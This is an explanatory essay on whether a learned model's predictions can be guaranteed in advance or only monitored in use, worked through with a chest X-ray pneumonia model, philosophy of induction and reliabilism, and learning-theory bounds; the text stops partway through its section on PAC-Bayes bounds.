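# Can a Learned Model's Outputs Be Guaranteed Before Use, or Only Monitored?

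## What would count as a guarantee about a learned model's output?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. Spam filters, speech recognisers, chatbots and programs that read medical images are all learned models. Developers choose a general form of program, a measure of error and a collection of examples with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the errors on the examples are small. A reader can compare a conventional program's written rules with what the program is supposed to do, but nobody wrote down the rules that a learned model follows.

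A guarantee is a statement that a named property holds for named inputs, under stated assumptions, with certainty or with a stated probability. It is an open question whether anyone can establish such a statement about a learned model before people rely on it. The alternative is to monitor the model by checking its inputs, outputs or errors during use, and to rely on it less, or not at all, when the checks find problems.

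### A pneumonia model changes hospitals

Suppose developers at hospital A train a model on that hospital's archive to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model does well when they test it on held-out patients, whose X-rays they kept out of training. Hospital B then starts using it. What does hospital B know about the first flag it gets?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran a version of this with 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model they trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients,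 0.717 on NIH patients and 0.756 on Indiana patients. The drop in Indiana was not statistically significant, since the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Performance fell significantly in three of five such comparisons.

A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together looked much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but its AUC in Indiana was only 0.815. This is partly because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital from the image was right on more than 99.9% of test images from the two sites, helped by a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

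Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to find out whether pneumonia models exploit this. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% in both sources, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% in the Mount Sinai sample and 0.1% in the NIH sample, the model scored 0.899 on new patients from those sources but only 0.641 in Indiana. The model that tested better on its own sources therefore did worse on outside patients. No programmer had written a rule about tokens or hospitals, and none could simply look one up among the network's 6,963,081 parameters, even though that is a small network by present standards.

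### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts: the property, the set of inputs it covers, the assumptions it needs, and its strength, which is either certainty or a probability. Splitting a claim into these parts makes it easier to see what is missing. Here are three claims that someone might make about the X-ray model.

| Claim | Property | Inputs | Assumptions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
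| Test claim: "Its accuracy at hospital A is within five points of its score on 1,000 held-out patients" | Test score close to true accuracy | Patients of the kind hospital A receives | Testers drew the 1,000 independently from those patients, and nobody used them to build the model | At least 98%, over the draw of the test patients |
| Pixel claim: "Changing each pixel by at most one grey level never removes the flag from this X-ray" | The flag stays | All images that close to one stored X-ray | The program in use computes the same function as the one analysed | Certainty |
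| Purchase claim: "It will catch nine in ten pneumonias at hospital B next year" | At least 90% of cases flagged | Next year's patients at hospital B | None stated | None stated |

Hospital B wants the purchase claim, but as it stands that claim is a forecast. It becomes a guarantee only when someone adds the missing columns, for instance by assuming that hospital B's patients and images are statistically like hospital A's. The pixel claim is certain, but it covers only a tiny set of images and would still be true if the flag were a mistake.

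The property being guaranteed needs to be chosen as carefully as the rest of the guarantee. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. Even when a model catches the same share of cases at every site, the share of its flags that are correct can differ widely. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately at each site so that the Mount Sinai model caught 95% of pneumonias. Its flags were then correct 48.2% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% of the time at NIH.

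A strong guarantee is also easy to misread. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that a guarantee like the test claim holds only before the testers draw their sample. The 98% is how often the procedure of drawing and scoring a sample gives an accurate answer. Any particular 1,000 patients may be unrepresentative, and the testers can't tell that from the score. The 98% is also not the probability that the flag on a particular patient is right.

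### Proof and timing are separate matters

Claims about a model's output differ in how they are justified and when they are established. A claim is a priori if reasoning alone justifies it, without evidence about the world; otherwise it is empirical. People can establish a claim before the model runs on the cases they will rely on it for, or while it is running on them. These two distinctions are separate, but people often treat "proved" as meaning "established in advance" and "observed" as meaning "discovered in use".

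The test on held-out patients comes before use, but it is empirical, because somebody had to X-ray real people and find out what was wrong with them. A proof of the pixel claim also comes before use, and it is a priori except that it takes the network's weights (its main parameters) as given. Those weights came from data, and which weights are in hospital B's copy is an empirical fact. But the output on any image follows from the weights and the image by arithmetic, so engineers who do formal verification can prove things about the network as they would about any other function. The proof does not depend on whom hospital B X-rays.

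Comparing flags with later diagnoses at hospital B is empirical and happens during use. Some methods combine a proof completed before use with observations made during use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a model's average expected error over time passes a set limit, together with a proof that bounds the probability of a false alarm. The proof covers the alarm's behaviour and doesn't limit how often the pneumonia model is wrong.

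### Hume's problem of induction

Relying on hospital A's test results for a patient at hospital B, or for hospital A's own patients next month, means going from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning supports that step.

Hume began by dividing the objects of enquiry into two kinds. Relations of ideas, such as three times five equalling half of thirty, can be proved by thought alone. Matters of fact can't be proved this way, because denying one never involves a contradiction. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but the claim that it won't is still intelligible. Hume used the example of bread, which has nourished people so far, so everyone expects the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. He asked what argument leads from the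 past experience to the expectation.

Hume reasoned that we cannot prove by logic alone that the future will conform to the past, because nature could change its course without contradiction. For example, something might fall from the clouds that resembles snow in every other way but tastes of salt. Nor can we prove it from experience, because all arguments from experience already assume it. So no non-circular argument shows that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Relying on an observed regularity to continue, without proof that it will, is an inductive bet.

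Hume thought that reasoning cannot lead people from past experience to beliefs about the future, but that habit does. He also thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Scholars still disagree about how sceptical he meant his conclusion to be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

Two of the replies the encyclopedia surveys bear closely on hospital B. The first makes a weaker claim, that reasoning can perhaps show the next loaf will *probably* nourish. That reply leads into probability theory and its assumptions. The second denies that all inductive inferences depend on one general principle of uniformity. The future resembles the past only in some respects, and someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect that to continue for ever. On this view, each inference rests on a narrower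 presupposition that needs its own evidence, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Philosophers disagree about whether the regress is any better than the circle, but it does give hospital B a manageable question. Its staff need to know about scanners, patients and the way radiologists write reports, rather than whether nature in general is uniform.

### What "alike" means in statistics

Statisticians replace Hume's idea of resemblance with conditions on probabilities. A distribution gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer in a given setting. If X is an X-ray and Y is the correct answer, pneumonia or not, then hospital A has a distribution P(X, Y) that covers both what the images look like and who is ill.

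Independent sampling means that every case comes from the same distribution and that no draw affects another. This can fail even within one hospital. The NIH collection held 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 each, and X-rays of the same patient are not independent. Zech and colleagues therefore kept all of each NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images in the same group, so that no patient appeared in both the training data and the test data.

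Exchangeability is the weaker assumption that the order of the cases carries no information, so any ordering was equally likely. If someone shuffles the files of 1,000 patients and deals them out one at a time, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, because each file dealt changes which files remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls exchangeability a natural way to formalise Hume's supposition that the past resembles the future.

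With that assumption, probability theory does yield predictions. Suppose the model has been right on 90 of 100 cases, the cases form part of an exchangeable sequence, and before seeing any of them we treated every possible long-run success rate as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the successes and two to the trials, then gives the chance of a correct answer on the next case:

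(90 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 0.89

The arithmetic can be proved without data, but whether the next patient, the first from hospital B, is exchangeable with the other hundred is an empirical question.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained or tested on and that of the data it receives in use. Because P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y), a change in either factor can cause a shift. P(Y), the share of patients with pneumonia, may change, or P(X | Y), how sick and healthy chests look in the images, may change because hospital B has different scanners. The standard for deciding Y can also change. Mount Sinai's labels counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report merely raised the possibility of pneumonia, a looser rule than the other two sites used.

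Data can shift even within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that identifies COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, whose collection period ran almost a year longer. A model can also cause a shift itself, which Grote and colleagues discuss as performativity. For example, if doctors treat flagged patients sooner, next year's X-rays will show fewer advanced pneumonias.

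### Guarantees in advance, or a bet that needs watching

One camp holds that some kinds of guarantee are available before use, despite Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, grant that no method can learn from data without some built-in bias, but deny that this makes all methods equally unjustified. Many standard methods take an explicit set of candidate rules as well as the data, and mathematicians can prove how well a method does relative to whichever set the user picks. They can show in this way that choosing the candidate with the fewest training errors is more sensible than choosing the one with the most. On this view, nobody in any field has a guarantee without premises. A conditional guarantee also rests on stated assumptions that people can examine. Hospital B can compare scanners, count its pneumonias and test the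 model on its own archive before the first live case.

The opposing camp accepts the theorems but doubts that they help someone who cannot vouch for their assumptions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction, and says its practical success has not removed the philosophical problem of induction. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, write that there is no mathematical guarantee that a model will perform as well in deployment as it did in the laboratory, and give the example of a medical imaging model moved to a hospital with different equipment. They add that the usual assumptions often fail and that the failure is often impossible to detect. If so, relying on a model is a bet, and the responsible course is to keep checking its performance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) sets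 out a method for doing this when the data's distribution may change at every step. The method signals when the risk is in danger of exceeding the level the user has set.

The first camp can point to weaknesses in monitoring. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of models that answer only when sufficiently confident, tested monitoring against a small change in how inputs relate to correct answers. The monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and by then the system had already served those users. Monitoring is also inductive, since last month's error rate is evidence about next month's only if the two months are alike. The second camp can reply that a monitored system can at least be stopped when problems appear, whereas a theorem includes no way to detect that its assumption has become false. The second camp can cite the same study, which limits all its formal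 guarantees to the distribution on which it certified them.

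## Does a good track record justify believing an opaque model?

When hospital B considers relying on the pneumonia model, the model already has a record of successes and failures on patients whom doctors diagnosed by other means. But the hospital cannot trace how the model produced any single flag. Philosophers call a computation epistemically opaque when nobody can identify all the elements that matter to its result, and the pneumonia model is opaque in this sense.

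Hume's problem of induction applies to every track record, whether of a model, a thermometer or a doctor. People still treat some track records as good enough to justify belief, and philosophers disagree about whether an opaque model's record can be good enough.

### Process reliabilism and the generality problem

In his 1979 essay *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that is likely to produce true beliefs. This view, called process reliabilism, doesn't require the believer to understand the process. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about retinas. Process reliabilism is a form of externalism, which holds that a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of.

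Reliabilism applies easily to machine learning. As Vandenburgh points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), if a doctor believes whatever the model outputs, her chance of forming a true belief is the model's accuracy over the relevant cases. But it is hard to decide which cases are relevant.

Suppose the model has read 10,000 scans. It was right on 95% of the 9,000 from hospital A and on 70% of the 1,000 from hospital B. Those 1,000 include 100 scans of intensive-care patients, and it was right on only half of these. The model now flags an intensive-care patient's scan at hospital B, and a doctor there believes it. We could describe the process behind her belief as believing the model about a chest X-ray (92.5% reliable), about a hospital B X-ray (70%) or about an intensive-care patient at hospital B (50%). All three descriptions are true, and whether her belief is justified under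 reliabilism depends on which one we choose, which is known as the generality problem.

Choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve the problem. With enough detail, the class contains only this one scan, so the process is 100% reliable if the flag is correct and 0% reliable if it isn't. A belief would then be justified exactly when it was true. Some philosophers instead classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind, such as the evidence she uses or the steps in her reasoning. But a doctor who sees only the flag uses the same kind of evidence and reasoning every time, so this puts all 10,000 scans in one class and hides the difference between the hospitals.

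Grote and colleagues describe another answer, from the philosopher Buijsman. He keeps the process broad but measures its reliability over a local range of inputs similar to the one at hand. The range has to be large enough that the model's success within it isn't an accident. He restricts the range partly because almost any image classifier is unreliable over all possible images, which include random noise and overturned buses. Yet we seem justified in believing a well-tested classifier about the kinds of pictures it handles well.

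Local reliability is a better target for hospital B than reliability everywhere. But someone still has to define which X-rays count as similar, and two that look alike to a radiologist can differ in ways that the network responds to. The doctor also can't tell from the flag whether her patient's scan falls within the range where the model is reliable. As an externalist, Buijsman can say that she is justified anyway if it does, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs evidence that its patients' scans fall within that range.

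### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has tried to say what such evidence would look like. He and Nico Formanek first set out their theory, computational reliabilism, in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to algorithms used across the sciences. Goldman's reliabilism says that reliability justifies belief, whereas computational reliabilism also asks which signs entitle people to call an algorithm reliable. The original version has four such indicators:

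- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended, and validation compares its outputs with data about the world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers test whether the program still performs well when conditions vary.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including those of the techniques from which developers built the program.
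- Expert knowledge, which covers both the skills of the people who build and test the program and the judgement of specialists in the field where others will use it.

None of these requires anyone to understand how the network reaches a particular output. They also go beyond accuracy, and Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* uses an example to show why they should. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else by their faces. It scored an AUC of 0.954. To check that the network hadn't memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. The network succeeded by ordinary technical standards, but Durán argues that its results justified no belief about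 whether anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the researchers did not connect their network to any accepted theory of it.

Durán uses the same case to argue against the view that justification requires transparency, meaning methods that connect an algorithm's inner workings to its outputs. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate which features mattered most. If a program predicts flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán objects that pointing to the functions that produced an output can't justify believing it, because this uses the algorithm as evidence for its own output. A full account of how Wu and Zhang's network measured mouths and eyes would explain its outputs but wouldn't make them more credible.

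This argument works against someone who thinks an explanation is enough by itself, but it is less convincing against using explanations to look for faults. If a tool shows that the pneumonia model relies on the metal token at the edge of the image, the hospital can compare this with what doctors know about pneumonia. The comparison isn't circular, because the doctors' knowledge didn't come from the network, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could argue along these lines. But Grote and colleagues report that leading explanation tools can be fooled, can contradict one another and are sometimes wrong. A hospital that relies on such a tool therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable, which raises the question of track records again.

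Grote and colleagues also have a more basic worry that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Its indicators about past use and expert judgement work well in a field that already has settled standards for using a model's outputs, but learned models disrupt those standards when they arrive. Radiologists at hospital B can't apply an established practice for weighing a flag against their own reading if none exists yet, and they wanted the philosophers to help them work one out.

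Durán also gives no rule for combining the indicators into an overall judgment of reliability. He says that they come in degrees, that none guarantees reliability, and that he has not settled how to rank them or what to do when they conflict. If the pneumonia model passes validation but the hospital's radiologists distrust it, the theory implies that both facts matter but gives the hospital little help in weighing them.

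Durán also accepts that a model may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but says that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgements of local doctors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a recommendation can differ from local doctors' judgements without being wrong, and Durán cites reports that many of the claims for the program were exaggerated. The example still shows that hospital B would be unwise to treat a history of use elsewhere as if it were the hospital's own.

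### Duede's case against relying on past success

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He denies that any familiar kind of justification, including what he calls brute induction (reliance on past success alone), explains why.

The record of deep learning in general doesn't help justify believing a particular model, because nobody has counted the failed attempts and scientists don't judge individual models by that record anyway. A model's own record on test data is better evidence, but Duede gives two reasons why it isn't enough. The first is underspecification, which means that training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use, so their test scores can't be used to tell them apart. The second is that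 in many fields, each kind of rare event is uncommon but rare events as a whole are common, so a test set may contain plenty of unusual cases and still miss most of them. Opacity makes both problems worse, because scientists can't inspect the network to find out which regularities it has learned.

Duede then asks whether we could trust networks as we trust scientific instruments. Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, a radioactive particle sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Duede argues that a network differs from instruments like the Geiger counter because its output depends on a mathematical function rather than a particular physical process, and that it differs from a simulation because scientists who run a simulation know which principles its procedure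 applies and when those principles hold.

He also doesn't think that our justification for believing experts extends to networks. A physicist may accept a theorem without checking the proof because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. But even if we grant that a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen was more sceptical, arguing in 2023 that science depends on trust between people and that an opaque program isn't a suitable object of trust, so we have no satisfactory account of how science that uses such programs can be trustworthy. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that trust in such science doesn't require full transparency.

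People have also trusted instruments on their record without knowing how they worked, and Duede thinks such trust can be justified, although his argument might seem to rule it out. He discusses seventeenth-century astronomers, who didn't know how their lenses magnified, and alchemists, who tested acidity with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. He argues that a physical process connected each instrument to what it measured, and that experiments could establish the limits within which it behaved consistently. Mercury, for example, always expands at the same rate when heated within those limits.

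This argument is only partly convincing. Someone without a theory of heat also has to infer from past cases that mercury always expands at the same rate. A digital thermometer calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, and a pneumonia flag also begins with a physical process, because the patient's lungs affect the X-rays that reach the detector. A fixed network will normally give the same output for the same image, so inconsistency isn't the problem either.

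A more plausible difference is how far test results extend to untested cases. If a thermometer is right at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, we can expect it to be about right at 25, because few things affect the mercury and small changes in temperature have small effects. A good score on hospital A's images gives us much less reason to expect correct answers on images from a new scanner. Images vary in many ways, and Vandenburgh cites research in which changing a single pixel changed a classifier's answer.

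So Duede's argument does prove too much if it claims that opacity alone makes a good record worthless. A more plausible version is that a record justifies belief only when combined with evidence about the conditions in which it will hold. Duede could accept this, since he is criticizing reliance on past success alone. He sees promise in experiments that probe how a network behaves, which is somewhat like how Galileo improved telescopes without an adequate theory of optics. Duede regards this as a new category of justification, but Grote and colleagues object that he doesn't say what it would involve beyond better tools for interpreting networks.

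### Being right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh grants that a reliable model can justify belief, but argues that this isn't enough for trust. He defines trust as treating the model's output as sufficient for belief, and says it requires users to be in a position to know the output is correct.

Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have accepted that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Suppose a stopped clock shows 8:14 and you happen to look at it at 8:14. Your belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but you were lucky. Vandenburgh compares this with a model that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took the negative examples from an NIH collection and the positive ones from another collection online, and the model learned to use differences between the collections, including how much space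 was above the patient's shoulders. When those differences lead the model to a correct diagnosis, users who believe it are also right by luck.

The luck in this case is built into the method, so Vandenburgh thinks some models are closer to another example, in which a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right about 80% of the time, but we learn nothing about this particular crash from that figure, and a court should keep investigating. Similarly, if a program's accuracy is high only because the disease is rare, we learn little about a particular patient from it.

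He makes the missing ingredient more precise with the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Let w be the actual situation and let d(w, w′) measure how different another situation w′ is from it. The belief is safe if it is true in every situation w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the person still holds it. The difference between two images can't serve as this distance, because moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a Covid patient's, and the images would be identical although the situations are very different.

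Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a model misdiagnoses SARS, a related disease, as Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the model's Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the model would still have diagnosed Covid. This resembles Goldman's case of a driver who correctly identifies a real barn in an area full of convincing fake ones. Vandenburgh doesn't require protection against every conceivable error, so a model can provide knowledge even if an attacker could fool it, as long as such attacks are unlikely where the model is used.

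Nor must everything inside the model be relevant to the task. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 whenever z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0, and if x is 1, then z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. An explanation tool could correctly report that y affected the calculation, and someone might wrongly conclude that the model was unreliable. A suspicious explanation is a reason to test the model on altered inputs, for example by pairing healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's image. Researchers who did this with Covid models found that performance got worse.

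Knowledge is a demanding standard for medicine, where doctors often have to act before they know, but Vandenburgh applies it to cases in which the output ends the inquiry. A flag that falls well short of knowledge can still be a good reason to order another test. What a hospital needs from the model therefore depends partly on how its doctors will use the output.

### The comparison with drug trials

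Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that medicine could treat opaque models the same way. Much medical knowledge consists of associations that no developed theory explains, but randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, can still show that a drug helps.

In one trial of this kind, researchers randomly assigned the mammograms of 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme either to two human readers or to one human reader with an AI system. Ratti and Zuchowski report in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that the two groups had similar cancer detection rates in the initial results and that the AI system considerably reduced the staff's workload. This is better evidence for a hospital than an accuracy score, because the researchers tested the model together with the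 people who used it. The evidence is still limited to that system in that screening programme.

Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the comparison with drugs is valuable because it suggests how to investigate models, but that it doesn't show the same kind of trial will work for them. Drawing on earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, they say that a trial programme produces information as well as a drug. It establishes the dose, the timing, the suitable patients and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful, all of which must be known before a molecule counts as a treatment.

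Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers supply a similar package with a learned model. It would state what the model is for, the conditions under which it works (including the training data, the hardware and the intended users), how well it performs, and why the developers chose those measures of performance. They distinguish two kinds of reliability. Ensemble-reliability means that the model works under the conditions described in the package. Use-reliability means that people can use the package to judge whether the model will work somewhere new. For example, if hospital B knew how hospital A's scanners processed images, it could compare that processing with its own.

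This answers part of Duede's complaint, since the hospital would no longer be relying on past success alone. But the package depends on its developers knowing what matters. If they didn't realise that their model was using a metal token, they would have no reason to list tokens among its operating conditions.

### Moral justification

The purpose of a model also affects what its users owe other people. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people who adopt machine learning are implicitly reliabilists, and that reliability doesn't provide the moral justification needed in high-stakes settings. It recommends surrounding the model's outputs with robust human processes, which it calls a moral "wrapper". If hospital B sends a patient home because the model didn't flag her X-ray, a good success rate doesn't determine who should review that decision or answer for a mistake.

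The moral and epistemic questions partly overlap. Vandenburgh notes that people can reasonably object when an algorithm uses the wrong features to make a decision about them, and this objection is partly about how well the algorithm works. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, go further and argue that nobody can assess the reliability of a belief-forming process that uses a computer without considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. An error rate that is acceptable for deciding which X-ray a radiologist reads first may be far too high for deciding who gets antibiotics.

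Schmidt and Blatt also think that a purely external justification isn't enough if computational reliabilism is to guide action, because the person acting needs her own grounds for thinking the process is reliable. A doctor can't personally check the training data, the validation study and the hospital's scanners, so having such grounds typically requires institutions that divide up the checking. Even if she never understands the network, she could know who tested it on her hospital's patients and what they found.

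## Can learning theory justify predictions about unseen cases?

A doctor who knows who tested the pneumonia model, and on which patients, must still infer how well it will work on her own patients. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of inference. Some of its theorems seem to imply that no learning method is better than any other at predicting unseen cases, while others put a limit on how often a learned rule will be wrong about them. Both kinds of theorem are correct, but they rest on different assumptions.

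### The no-free-lunch theorem in miniature

Suppose a learner receives only three yes-or-no facts about each X-ray. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and each has a correct label, 0 or 1. The learner sees five of the inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three, and all eight fit the five labeled inputs equally well.

If the five known labels are all 0, it seems sensible to predict 0 for the rest. This gets all three right under one of the eight labellings, two right under three of them, one right under another three and none right under the last. The average is

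(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5

A learner that always predicts 1 also averages 1.5 correct guesses, as does every other learner. For any three guesses, one of the eight possible labellings matches all three, three match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none.

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. If we average uniformly over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learner's expected error on inputs outside its training data is exactly one half. Wolpert concluded that standard methods have no formal justification, including cross-validation, which picks the learning method that does best on data left out of training. In his view, picking the one that does worst is equally justified. Some philosophers have read the theorems as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism.

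The result counts errors only on unseen inputs, whereas learning theorists usually count errors on all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this often makes almost no difference, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the result. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million.

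### From equal averages to scepticism

The sceptical conclusion drawn from this arithmetic depends on the uniform average. Giving the eight labellings equal weight means assuming that three fair coin tosses, independent of everything the learner has seen, decide the remaining labels. No amount of data would help predict those tosses. Rao and colleagues made this point in a 1995 analysis, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss. The uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so all methods do equally well there.

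The tie disappears if the weights are uneven. Suppose we give a weight of one half to the labelling in which all three remaining labels are 0, and divide the rest equally among the other seven labellings. The learner that predicts 0 then gets 2.14 of the three labels right on average, and the contrary learner gets 0.86.

Wolpert answered that nobody has an a priori reason to prefer those weights. Other weights would favour the contrary learner just as much, and averaging over all possible weightings restores the tie. He thought the users of a method had to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this averaging repeats the uniform assumption one level up, and that Wolpert is the one who has to defend it. They also doubt that probabilities over possible worlds make sense here. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave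 up the idea that a uniform distribution is the neutral choice. If they are physical chances, Wolpert doesn't explain what process would generate learning problems at random.

A weaker theorem holds without averaging. For every method that turns data alone into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, every learner trained on at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error above one quarter in some situation that another learner predicts perfectly.

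Every learner must therefore favour some ways of extending the data over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias. For example, many image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which biases them towards treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

### A bound for a finite set of rules

The positive theorems begin with a set of candidate rules. Suppose the developers at hospital A choose a finite set H of rules before seeing any data, and then draw n patients independently from one distribution. A rule's training error is the share of those patients it is wrong about. Its true error is the probability that it is wrong about a new patient from the same distribution.

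Take a single rule that the developers fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the sample makes this rule look better than it is by more than ε:

P(true error − training error > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

But the developers choose their rule after looking at the data, and among many candidates some may look good by luck. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If H contains |H| rules, the chance that the sample flatters any of them by more than ε is therefore at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the developers will accept, and solving for ε gives

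ε = √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H, including whichever one the developers choose, has a true error at most ε above its training error.

Let H contain 2¹⁰⁰ rules, which is more than a million million million million million. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so

ε = √(72.3 / 20,000) ≈ 0.06

A rule that is wrong on 4% of the training patients then has a true error of at most about 10%. For a single rule fixed in advance, the gap between training error and true error would be at most 1.2 percentage points. A held-out test of 10,000 extra patients would give roughly the same margin. Searching through 2¹⁰⁰ rules adds less than five points, because the number of rules affects the bound only through its logarithm.

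The derivation does not depend on what pneumonia looks like, and holds even in the coin-toss world of the no-free-lunch theorem. In that world, if there are far more possible inputs than examples, any rule chosen in advance will be wrong about half the time. The bound then implies that, with 95% probability, no rule in H will have a training error much below 44%. The two theorems are compatible because, in a coin-toss world, very rarely does any rule in H have a low training error.

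### Why counting weights gives no information

The bound seems to apply to neural networks too, since a computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits, so the number of possible networks is finite. At 32 bits each, the nearly 7 million parameters of Zech and colleagues' network take up about 223 million bits, so H contains 2 to the power of 223 million settings. With 10,000 patients, the formula gives a gap of at most 88, or 8,800 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless, and researchers call such bounds vacuous. Reducing the gap to six points this way would take more than 21 billion X-rays.

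Mathematicians have better measures of a set's richness than the number of rules in it. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains the best known, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A learning method with a guarantee that holds for every distribution exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. For example, sine curves whose only parameter is frequency can fit any labelling of arbitrarily large collections of inputs, so their VC dimension is infinite.

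A better count still doesn't give a useful bound for large networks, however, because they can often fit training data whose labels are random. If coin tosses decided the labels, some setting of the weights would then have a training error of zero and a true error of 50%. Any bound that covers every setting and every distribution must therefore allow a gap of at least 50 percentage points between training error and true error. A useful bound has to take account of which setting the training found.

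### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The derivation above shares the risk of failure δ equally among the rules, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing the data, the developers can give each rule h a weight P(h), as long as the weights sum to no more than 1, and allow that rule a share δ × P(h) of the risk. The same steps then give

gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Equal weights of 1/|H| bring back the earlier formula. Unequal weights give the favoured rules a smaller gap and the rest a larger one.

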